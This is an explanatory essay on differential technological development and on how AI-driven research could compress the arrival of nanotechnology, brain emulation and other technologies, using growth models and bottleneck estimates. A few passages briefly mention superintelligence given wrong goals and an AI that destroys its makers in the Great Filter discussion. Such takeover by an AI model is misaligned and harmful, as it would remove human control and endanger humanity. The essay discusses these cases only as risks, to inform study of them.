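# Compressed technological arrivals after transformative AI, and what choices about their order remain

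## What did the debate about which technology should come first assume?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It might do so by taking over the work of human researchers, for example. Other powerful technologies, which people had expected decades apart, might then arrive within a few years of one another. Compression is this shortening of the time between arrivals. It matters to a debate, now about 25 years old, over the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. If one technology can protect against another, the protective one should come first.

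Four technologies recur in that debate. Engineered biology alters organisms by design, and its worst product would be a virus deadlier than any that evolved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a mousepox strain that killed every infected unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Atomically precise manufacturing, which older texts call molecular nanotechnology, means building structures with every atom in its specified place. Its central machine, an assembler, would make a wide range of objects from designs, feedstock chemicals and energy. The worst fear is a bacterium-sized robot that copies itself, feeds on organic matter and consumes the biosphere. Whole brain emulation, or "uploading", means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer.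 Superintelligence is a machine intellect far more capable than people at practically everything, and the danger is that its makers give it the wrong goals. Nobody has yet built a general assembler or emulated a human brain.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom's 2002 argument starts from the weakness of bans. In a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, even if it is banned. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on robots that replicate in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom argued that people can still affect how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive.

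Differential technological development is Bostrom's name for using that influence: slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. For nanotechnology it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could get hold of offensive capabilities. (Deploying, not just inventing. A defence that exists only as a design protects nobody.)

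Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Betz's map of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), gives the later wording, which singles out technologies that raise or lower existential risk. An existential risk threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary innovation policy, using low-emission energy as their model of how well-timed technology can curb a harm. Sandberg, in a related chapter in *Differential Technology Development*, emphasizes how technologies interact: where one reduces the risk of another, their relative timing should be changed so that the reduction does some good.

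The debate also rested on a broader assumption, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites a 2009 essay by Bostrom for it. Sandberg illustrates it with the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. Sandberg also surveys attempts to ban technologies, none of which fully succeeded. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when it is cheap, small and widely wanted.

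That is decent evidence against relying on bans but rather weak evidence for the conjecture itself, because one can always say that a missing technology just hasn't been developed yet. Nielsen (2024) adds in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Bans, like house locks, can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone who is determined to get past them. Nielsen's example is nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed certain designs by making them expensive to pursue, without any direct ban. On this view, society partly determines a technology's commercial potential, and some technologies may stay unbuilt for a very long time. But the debate about order doesn't require the full conjecture, because the timing of a dangerous technology is worth trying to influence as long as nobody can count on preventing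 it permanently.

Sandberg argues that the order of technologies can be changed because many of them develop slowly and independently of each other, which leaves their order largely to chance. For example, nothing obvious forced vaccines to come after long ocean voyages, and the reverse order could have spared the Americas their great epidemics. Rockets might have preceded nuclear weapons, and people could then have settled off the Earth before anyone could wreck it.

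The debate assumed that technologies develop slowly and independently. Slow development gives funders time to notice a danger and back a remedy. Independent development lets them advance the remedy without also speeding up the dangerous technology. Automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research with little or no human direction, would make both conditions less likely to hold, because the same systems could speed up many fields at once.

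### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom prefers that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to help them survive superintelligence. The 2002 paper describes one way superintelligence could help. Dangerous replicators look easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so there will probably be a period when an attack is possible but the defence does not yet exist. Superintelligence would shorten that period by speeding up nanotechnology research as a whole. On this argument, the dangers of superintelligence do not count against developing it first, because humanity has to face them at some point anyway.

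The book also argues that a superintelligence could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and that it would make fewer mistakes with new technologies because it would be more capable than people. Sandberg reports a broader version of the argument, covering biotechnology and nearly every other global risk, but adds that even a superintelligence may be unable to overcome some risks, and that its existence may create new ones.

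Nielsen argues that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, faster progress makes things worse. The 2002 paper does not rule this out. It assumes that defence catches up sooner but does not address whether attack also gets further ahead. Nielsen also finds the argument odd two decades later, because it classifies work on superintelligence as protective under differential technological development, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now do so. Other technologies are hard to classify too. A missile shield protects the country under it, but many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme thought it would make a first strike more tempting. Bostrom listed surveillance among the risk-reducing technologies, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Any policy of speeding up protective technologies has to account for disagreement among well-informed people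 about which technologies are protective.

Brain emulation was the awkward case. The 2002 paper allows one main exception to its order: if it matters that superintelligence comes through uploading and not through AI, then nanotechnology might usefully come first, because it would make uploading much easier. By 2014 Bostrom had three possible advantages of emulation over AI to weigh, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the doubts about each:

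- People would understand an emulation's performance better than an AI's. They would understand modified emulations much less well.
- Emulations would inherit human motives. Human motives are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to do useful work might not be faithful enough to keep them.
- The rise to superintelligence might go more slowly, which would help with control. It would also make it likelier that several rival powers emerge together.

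Research towards emulation might also yield "neuromorphic" AI first, meaning AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone's, which Bostrom regarded as unsafe. Even if emulation came first, a second transition, from emulations to AI, could follow. According to the guide, Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. The guide lists several conditions that favour promoting emulation, including an expectation that emulation and AI will arrive close together. The interval between arrivals was therefore already a minor part of the argument in 2014.

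### State risk and transition risk

Timing affects state risks and transition risks differently. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example. Without any means of deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a change, such as developing superintelligent AI, however long the change takes. A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, but a transition risk is not in itself a reason to hurry or delay, though there may be one in particular cases.

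Together, the two concepts lead to an argument for haste. Developing AI is a dangerous transition, but every year without it is also dangerous, so humanity should proceed carefully but without unnecessary delay. Sandberg describes this argument and calls it widely debated. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains how delay could instead lower total risk by leaving more time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, though it could also raise other risks.

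Much then depends on how large the state risks are. According to the reading-group guide, Bostrom judges them low compared with the transition risk from AI. The guide also records a dissent by Kenzi Amodei that appeals to the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars but no sign of any civilisation spreading among them, so some step on the way from a star to a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a takeover by an expansionist AI, because such an AI would be as visible from afar as its makers. It would then be some other disaster, perhaps one that comes before AI. The argument is ingenious but fragile. It relies on a contested way of reasoning from one's own existence, the hard step may well lie in the past, and, as a commenter on the guide objected, an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread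 into space.

Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more specific about timing. It considers the interests of people now alive and finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. It also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. How speed changes total risk in general is a separate calculation.

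Nanotechnology partly fits both categories. Developing it is a transition, but the period between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence is a state, which is worse the longer it lasts. In Bostrom's case for superintelligence first, the interval between nanotech attack and nanotech defence should therefore be short, but the interval between superintelligence and nanotechnology has to be long enough for somebody to use the superintelligence.

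### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developing AI carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that developing nanotechnology carries a 5% risk, or 1% if AI helps to manage it. Suppose also that both are transition risks and that nothing else can go wrong in between. The chance of surviving both is then the product of the two chances of survival, and the total risk is one minus that product.

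| Order of arrival | Chance of surviving both | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, with time to use its help | 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 10.9% |
| Nanotechnology first | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 | 14.5% |
| AI first, with too little time to use its help | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 14.5% |

The last two totals match because the order of multiplication does not change the product, so coming first gives no advantage in itself. The whole advantage of 3.6 percentage points comes from the AI's help, which takes time because people have to establish that they can trust the AI, use it to design defences, and then build and distribute them. If there is only an even chance that the interval is long enough for this, the total for AI first is 12.7%.

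The ranking can also flip. If Nielsen's worry comes true and AI mostly helps attackers, so that nanotechnology after AI carries an 8% risk instead of 1%, the total risk of AI first rises to 17.2%, which makes it clearly the worse choice. If putting nanotechnology first instead allows years of alignment research that cut the risk from AI to 6%, the total risk of nanotechnology first is 10.7%, slightly below the lowest risk for AI first. That result also requires a long interval, this time to prepare for AI.

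Bostrom expected superintelligence to make progress in nanotechnology much faster, and counted this as a benefit because defences would come sooner. But nanotechnology itself would also come sooner, so developing superintelligence first would shorten the interval between the two that makes this order worth having.

### Acceleration, compression and the irrelevance of order

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents a thought experiment in which the discoveries made from 1925 to 2025, including penicillin and the atomic bomb, all happen within a decade. The conclusion that such compression makes the debate about which technology should come first obsolete assumes that all later technologies arrive sooner, that the gaps between them shrink, and that their order stops mattering. The following sections examine each assumption.

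Technologies can arrive earlier without arriving closer together. In another invented case, AI able to replace researchers has just arrived and, at the old pace, nanotechnology is 20 years off and brain emulation 30. If both come 15 years sooner, they arrive in years 5 and 15, still ten years apart. If research in both fields runs ten times faster, they arrive in years 2 and 3. If nanotechnology speeds up tenfold and emulation only twofold, they arrive in years 2 and 15, and the gap grows to 13 years. If those speedups are reversed, emulation comes first, in year 3, and nanotechnology follows in year 10. In all four cases, the wait between AI and each later technology shrinks, and Bostrom's order depends on that wait.

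The order in which two technologies arrive can still matter when the gap between them is short. It depends on whether the gap is long enough to put protection in place. For example, nanotechnology might have arrived twenty years after AI, and a defence against it might have taken ten years. If AI makes everything ten times faster, the gap shrinks to two years but the defence takes only one, so developing AI first is as good a choice as before. If AI speeds up only the design work, while factories and agreements between governments still take five years, the two-year gap is too short.

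## Why might AI research bring other powerful technologies within a few years?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He called this rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI systems, an intelligence explosion. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom extended the argument to other technologies. Machines would do the inventing at the speed of computers, so technologies that might otherwise have taken people centuries to develop, such as uploading and self-replicating nanorobots, could follow soon after superintelligence. Bostrom called this a "telescoping of the future".

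In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much extra research would bring a century's technology forward, and how much AI could supply. They argue that AI could cause a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress.

### When AI research effort catches up

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, by multiplying two trends from early 2025. The number of copies of a model of a given ability that the same hardware could run was rising about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

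Part of their evidence for the first trend is falling prices. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The trend has continued. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that AI prices are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

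MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is 2,400% divided by 4%. Doubling times give a better feel for the difference. Human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort, at this rate, about every 11 weeks. An invented example, in which AI starts with a thousandth of the human effort, shows what follows:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
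|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 104 | 2.5 | 106.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 108.2 | 62.5 | 170.7 | 60% |
| 3 | 112.5 | 1,562.5 | 1,675 | 881% |

In year 1, total research effort grows only slightly faster than human effort alone. Two years later, AI does about 14 times as much research as people do.

The example assumes that AI effort counts as useful research from the start. But the 25-fold figure describes copies at a fixed level of ability, and a million copies of a system that cannot tell a promising experiment from a pointless one may add very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore base their argument on what happens after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. They think parity is likely within two decades and may be only years away. They consider 25-fold an underestimate after that point, because developers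 could use efficiency gains to run smarter models instead of more of them, and in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

### How much research makes a century of progress

More research does not bring proportionally more progress, for two reasons. First, researchers find the easy ideas first, so later progress takes more work ("fishing out"). The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technological progress continued at roughly the same rate. Second, researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work ("stepping on toes"), so 100 times the effort in a given year makes research only about 30 times faster.

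MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard kind of economic model in which research drives progress but research effort has to keep growing for progress to continue:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists measure by productivity, and g is its yearly growth rate. S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ represents the stepping-on-toes effect, and the paper sets it at 0.75. The exponent β represents the fishing-out effect and is 2.4. At that value, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by a factor of more than five.

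Growth stays constant when the rise in S^λ cancels the rise in A^β. That happens when g equals λ/β times the growth rate of effort, or 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century at that pace raises the level of technology about 3.5-fold, so a "century in a decade" means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

The paper's footnotes calculate the effort this takes in two stages. For technology to grow ten times faster at once, S^0.75 must rise tenfold, so effort (S) must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow ten times faster than usual, at 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620. A numerical check, also in the footnotes, has effort doubling every year instead, which is about a 1,000-fold increase over ten years, and the paper later uses this rounder number.

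Two scenarios describe how much AI research effort might grow in the decade after parity. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Algorithms still become 10,000 times more efficient and the hardware for running models still grows 1,000-fold, so AI research effort rises ten million-fold (10⁷), or about fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, training runs grow another 1,000-fold, algorithms become ten million times more efficient and the hardware for running models grows 10,000-fold, so AI research effort rises a hundred trillion-fold (10¹⁴).

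The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the increase in the conservative scenario. Its table gives 10⁷, but the later text gives a "ten billion-fold" increase, which is 10¹⁰. The table must be right, since 10,000 × 1,000 is 10⁷ and 5¹⁰ is very nearly the same. The error, which overstates the margin a thousandfold, also appears in Forethought's web version.

The margin matters because research also needs physical labour, laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by replacing S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of American research spending. If P does not grow, C must jump about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow at 57% a year instead of 40%. The requirement, calculated the same way as before, rises from 620 to about 7,400, which is still below the 10,000 that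 the paper allows for.

Solving the equation for effort that climbs smoothly over ten years gives the following amounts of progress, in years at the old pace:

| Rise in research effort over the decade | Thinking alone counts | Physical labour and equipment stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 43 years | 27 years |
| 1,000-fold | 81 years | 46 years |
| 10,000-fold | 126 years | 72 years |
| Ten million-fold (conservative scenario) | 280 years | 171 years |
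| Ten billion-fold (the figure in the text) | 441 years | 280 years |
| Hundred trillion-fold (aggressive scenario) | 660 years | 430 years |

These numbers are a little lower than the paper's, probably because the paper counts the decade in coarser steps. Its conservative scenario brings more than 300 years of progress. On this calculation, a 10,000-fold rise is not quite enough for a century of progress if equipment stays fixed, but a ten million-fold rise is more than enough, so the conclusion still holds.

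### Can thinking replace experiments?

The formula C^0.7 × P^0.3 favors AI by assuming that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Economists also use formulas in which two inputs substitute less easily. Suppose thinking and physical work keep the same weights, but the elasticity of substitution between them is one half instead of one. Then even infinite thinking, with physical work fixed, raises total research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade brings at most about 18 years of progress, however large the AI workforce is.

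MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that physical work would change. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of labour on choosing and designing the most useful experiments. They could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and later to staff them with robots. All this is plausible, but it doesn't determine the elasticity, which surely differs between fields.

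Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of the model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each multiplication of effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Without fishing out, a ten million-fold rise in effort makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% that this version takes as normal. When fishing out is included, they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", but they still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That is a reasonable reading of the model, but their confidence comes from their view of how well thinking can replace experiments, not from the enormous exponents.

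The century of progress is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could account for it even if medicine made no progress. This makes their conclusion easier to reach but less useful for the debate about the order in which technologies arrive, because a century's worth of average progress could include both nanotechnology and brain emulation or neither of them.

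### Amodei's compressed 21st century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts that it would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, and calls this the compressed 21st century. The AI would work as a "virtual biologist" that not only analyses data but also designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or people, and invents new methods.

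The argument starts from how biology advances. By Amodei's estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and it is often a technique for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. More talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for three reasons:

- A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
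- They often come years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
- Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel.

The third reason is the most relevant to speed and the hardest to check in advance. The first is weaker than it looks, because funding and good students also go to people who have already succeeded. Missed connections such as CRISPR also look easier to make in hindsight. Still, Amodei's argument requires only that enough discoveries were overdue, not that all of them were.

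Amodei is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time, some discoveries have to wait for others, and too many things would need to work at the first attempt. No matter how clever the designer is, designing a microscope or a laboratory takes a certain minimum number of tries. Amodei is nevertheless open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

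Making 1,000 years of progress in ten years requires the same average speed as making 100 years of progress in one, but it allows more time for the first results. If every project needs several unavoidable rounds of experiment and AI can run any number of projects in parallel, few results appear at first and then many appear at about the same time. The fixed delay gives people some time after AI arrives, but parallel work leaves them little time between one later technology and the next.

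One objection to Amodei's forecast is that it underestimates later progress. After a few years at the pace he predicts, researchers would have instruments and experimental methods that would otherwise have been decades away, so today's delays would be a poor guide to theirs. Amodei partly agrees. He expects other constraints to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time as it is used to work around them. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise suggest that a century of progress in a decade may be an underestimate, and they expect machines that build more machines to remove further limits later. If they are right, progress would keep getting faster during the decade, and the later technologies would arrive closest together.

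### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

All these forecasts start from the point when AI can replace researchers. AI research is the best place to look for signs of that, because it needs little physical work and AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company expects research as a whole to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments indicate, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

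A sequel two months later, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often the agents succeeded without human help on different tasks (figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In October, they succeeded 46% of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

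Success rates that doubled or nearly tripled in seven months don't translate directly into speed. Suppose AI does half the work of a project instantly while people do the other half at their old pace. The project finishes twice as fast. To finish ten times as fast, AI must do nine-tenths of the work. This is why the model assumes AI that can do almost all of a researcher's thinking, and why even extensive partial automation can speed up research only modestly.

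Choosing and inventing research ideas may be part of that last tenth. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can make a discovery of their own. The models had to find a new training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers only one discovery in one field, but it is a more direct measure than task-completion rates of the ability the argument depends on.

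In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they expect of people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the independent evaluator METR, find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that the length of AI research tasks that models can generally complete was doubling about every seven months. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cites a METR estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work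 with 50% reliability. If task length kept doubling every seven months, models would be able to do a month of work at that reliability around early 2029. Even then, completing half of the tasks that someone else has specified would not amount to doing a researcher's job.

As of December 2026, AI does a large and growing share of the execution of AI research, while people still supply most of the direction. Parity, the model's starting point, has not arrived, but nothing in the evidence suggests it is decades away.

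### What if AI does not accelerate its own progress?

The intelligence explosion that Good described depends on a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce the next AI, which improves them further. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how many times software quality doubles when the research put into it doubles. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 for this number, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

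Progress accelerates only if the ratio is above one. In a simple version of the loop, where better software immediately means proportionally more research, a ratio of 1.2 makes each doubling of accumulated research take about 13% less time than the one before. With a ratio of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer, and progress slows after an initial burst. Because the range for this ratio extends well to both sides of one, Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%. That figure leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the real chance is lower.

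If the software loop can't sustain acceleration by itself, other feedback loops might help. AI could design better chips, and later AI and robots could build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 75% chance that software and chip design together would sustain acceleration, and about 90% if chip production is added. But these additional loops are slower. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while putting a new chip technology into large-scale use takes many months and building a factory takes years. Even the software loop is limited by how quickly developers can produce a new generation of AI, though they can improve an existing model faster than they can train a new one.

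The technology explosion does not require any of these loops to accelerate. The conservative scenario leaves out the software loop and still brings well over a century of progress in a decade, as long as AI reaches parity and can substitute for much of the physical work. It does require ten years of steady improvement from ordinary research, with algorithms becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year and the hardware for running models doubling each year.

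Suppose instead that algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year and hardware grows tenfold over the decade. AI research effort then rises about 580-fold. By the same equation, the decade still brings about 70 years of progress, or about 40 if physical labour and equipment stay fixed. If two fields sped up equally, technologies that would have come 20 years apart might come three to five years apart.

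The loop matters more for reaching parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before power and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. If that growth and ordinary algorithmic progress aren't enough to reach parity, then without the loop parity could come much later, and so could the technologies that depend on it.

AI researchers as a group have been less confident than Forethought. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, much as in earlier surveys going back to 2016. The median estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate dramatically after machines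 reach human level was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most respondents expected the acceleration but doubted that it would come quickly. A slower start would leave more time between AI and the technologies it makes possible.

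## Which fields would speed up most, and what would hold the others back?

The growth model averages progress over all fields, but AI would speed up some fields much more than others. Proving a theorem takes thought and computing time, while testing whether a drug prevents dementia also requires following patients for several years. As AI shortens some steps of a project, the steps it speeds up least come to take most of the time.

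### How slow steps limit a project

Suppose a project consists of steps that follow one another. If the first step takes a fraction f₁ of the time and AI makes it s₁ times faster, and likewise for the other steps, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of the original time that remains. The simplest case, in which only one part speeds up, is Amdahl's law from computer science.

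In a hypothetical project, thinking takes 60% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, laboratory work takes 35% and becomes 25 times faster, and the other 5% is waiting that nobody can shorten. The project then takes 0.6% + 1.4% + 5%, or 7%, of its original time, so it goes about 14 times faster. If thinking, laboratory work and waiting instead take 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the same AI and robots reduce the total to 21.7%, a 4.6-fold speedup. Even infinitely fast thinking and laboratory work would speed up the first project only 20-fold and the second only fivefold.

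Six kinds of bottleneck cause most of the delay:

- Serial experiments form a chain in which each depends on the result of the one before, so adding laboratories does not shorten it.
- Cells, tumours and laboratory animals grow at their own pace.
- Equipment is scarce, and so are some raw materials. Particle physics needs facilities that take years to build.
- Data have gaps. Published papers often leave out failed experiments and details of method, and filling the gaps takes more experiments.
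- Human trials need volunteers, and then time for effects to appear.
- Approval depends on ethics committees, regulators and journals, which all have queues.

Some of these bottlenecks are easier to remove than others. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Institutions could choose to remove most of that delay, but they could not make a mouse mature within hours.

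In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the bottlenecks to matter more as AI improves. When new hypotheses take almost no effort to produce, the backlog moves to laboratory testing. They predict progress may be "highly jagged", with the fastest advances in fields where computers can check the results.

### Estimates for biomedical research

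Hebenstreit and colleagues made the most detailed estimate for a single area. They divide a biomedical project into nine tasks: synthesising existing knowledge, generating hypotheses, designing experiments, obtaining ethics approval and permits, carrying out experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, preparing a manuscript and publishing it. They count carrying out experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

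They then searched the literature up to March 2025 and extracted 20 speedup figures from 16 publications. Most were either low (below 3-fold) or high (above 10-fold for physical tasks and above 50-fold for cognitive ones). They estimate from the low group that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast, and from the high group that future AI could speed up physical tasks by up to 25-fold and cognitive tasks by up to 100-fold.

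The high figures come from narrow tasks in favourable conditions. An AI system called PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes each, a job that human editors say takes 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days. At half a day per experiment, a person would have needed 344 days, so the robot was about 43 times faster. But it worked around the clock and handled 16 samples at once, which is a gain in throughput. A chain of experiments that each need the previous result would gain much less. Hebenstreit and colleagues draw this distinction, but their 25-fold figure rests partly on cases like these.

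One estimate of the effect on a whole project uses a version of the speedup formula that includes a fixed amount of time nothing can compress. Its example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, 3 of which are spent waiting on biological processes.

| What AI speeds up | Length of project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 1× |
| Laboratory work 25-fold | 27.4 months | 1.3× |
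| Both kinds of work 2-fold | 19.5 months | 1.8× |
| Cognitive work 100-fold | 12.2 months | 3× |
| Cognitive work 100-fold, laboratory work 2-fold | 7.7 months | 4.7× |
| Cognitive work 100-fold, laboratory work 25-fold | 3.6 months | 10× |

The three months of waiting are 8% of the original project and 83% of the fastest one.

The tenfold speedup is probably too high, because the calculation counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks and so makes them 100 times faster too. Committees and journals probably won't change as quickly as the technology. If three of the 24 cognitive months are spent waiting for them, and that wait doesn't get shorter, the project takes 6.6 months and the speedup falls to 5.5-fold.

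Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers to assess their figures. The researchers had led or coordinated projects published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the example, with a similar split between cognitive and physical work. All seven who answered the question about experiment design thought the 100-fold figure was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. They were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four of seven found the figure plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing manuscripts and three of eight for publication.

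When asked what would limit acceleration, all eight respondents rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for people to set the direction of research a minor or insignificant limit. Some pointed to delays in their own work. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to wait three months after an intervention to measure its effect.

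Eight people are too few to represent biomedicine, but their doubts about laboratory work deserve some weight because they know from experience how long it takes and why. Their doubts about hypotheses and design are weaker evidence, since the survey asked about future systems that none of them had used.

### Mathematics and software

Mathematics has almost none of the six bottlenecks. Checking a proof can be hard, but it needs no cells, volunteers or permits, and a computer can do it if the proof is in a suitable formal language. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), most recent discoveries made with AI are in fields where verification is relatively fast. By August 2026, AI agents were solving several Erdős problems a month. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed these questions, and some had gone unsolved for decades.

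Most software is similar, because a programmer can run a test in seconds and try again. AI research is a partial exception, because researchers can only tell whether some ideas work by doing a full training run.

### Computational biology

Computational biologists search and model biological data. The search can be extremely fast, but what it finds usually needs confirmation in a laboratory.

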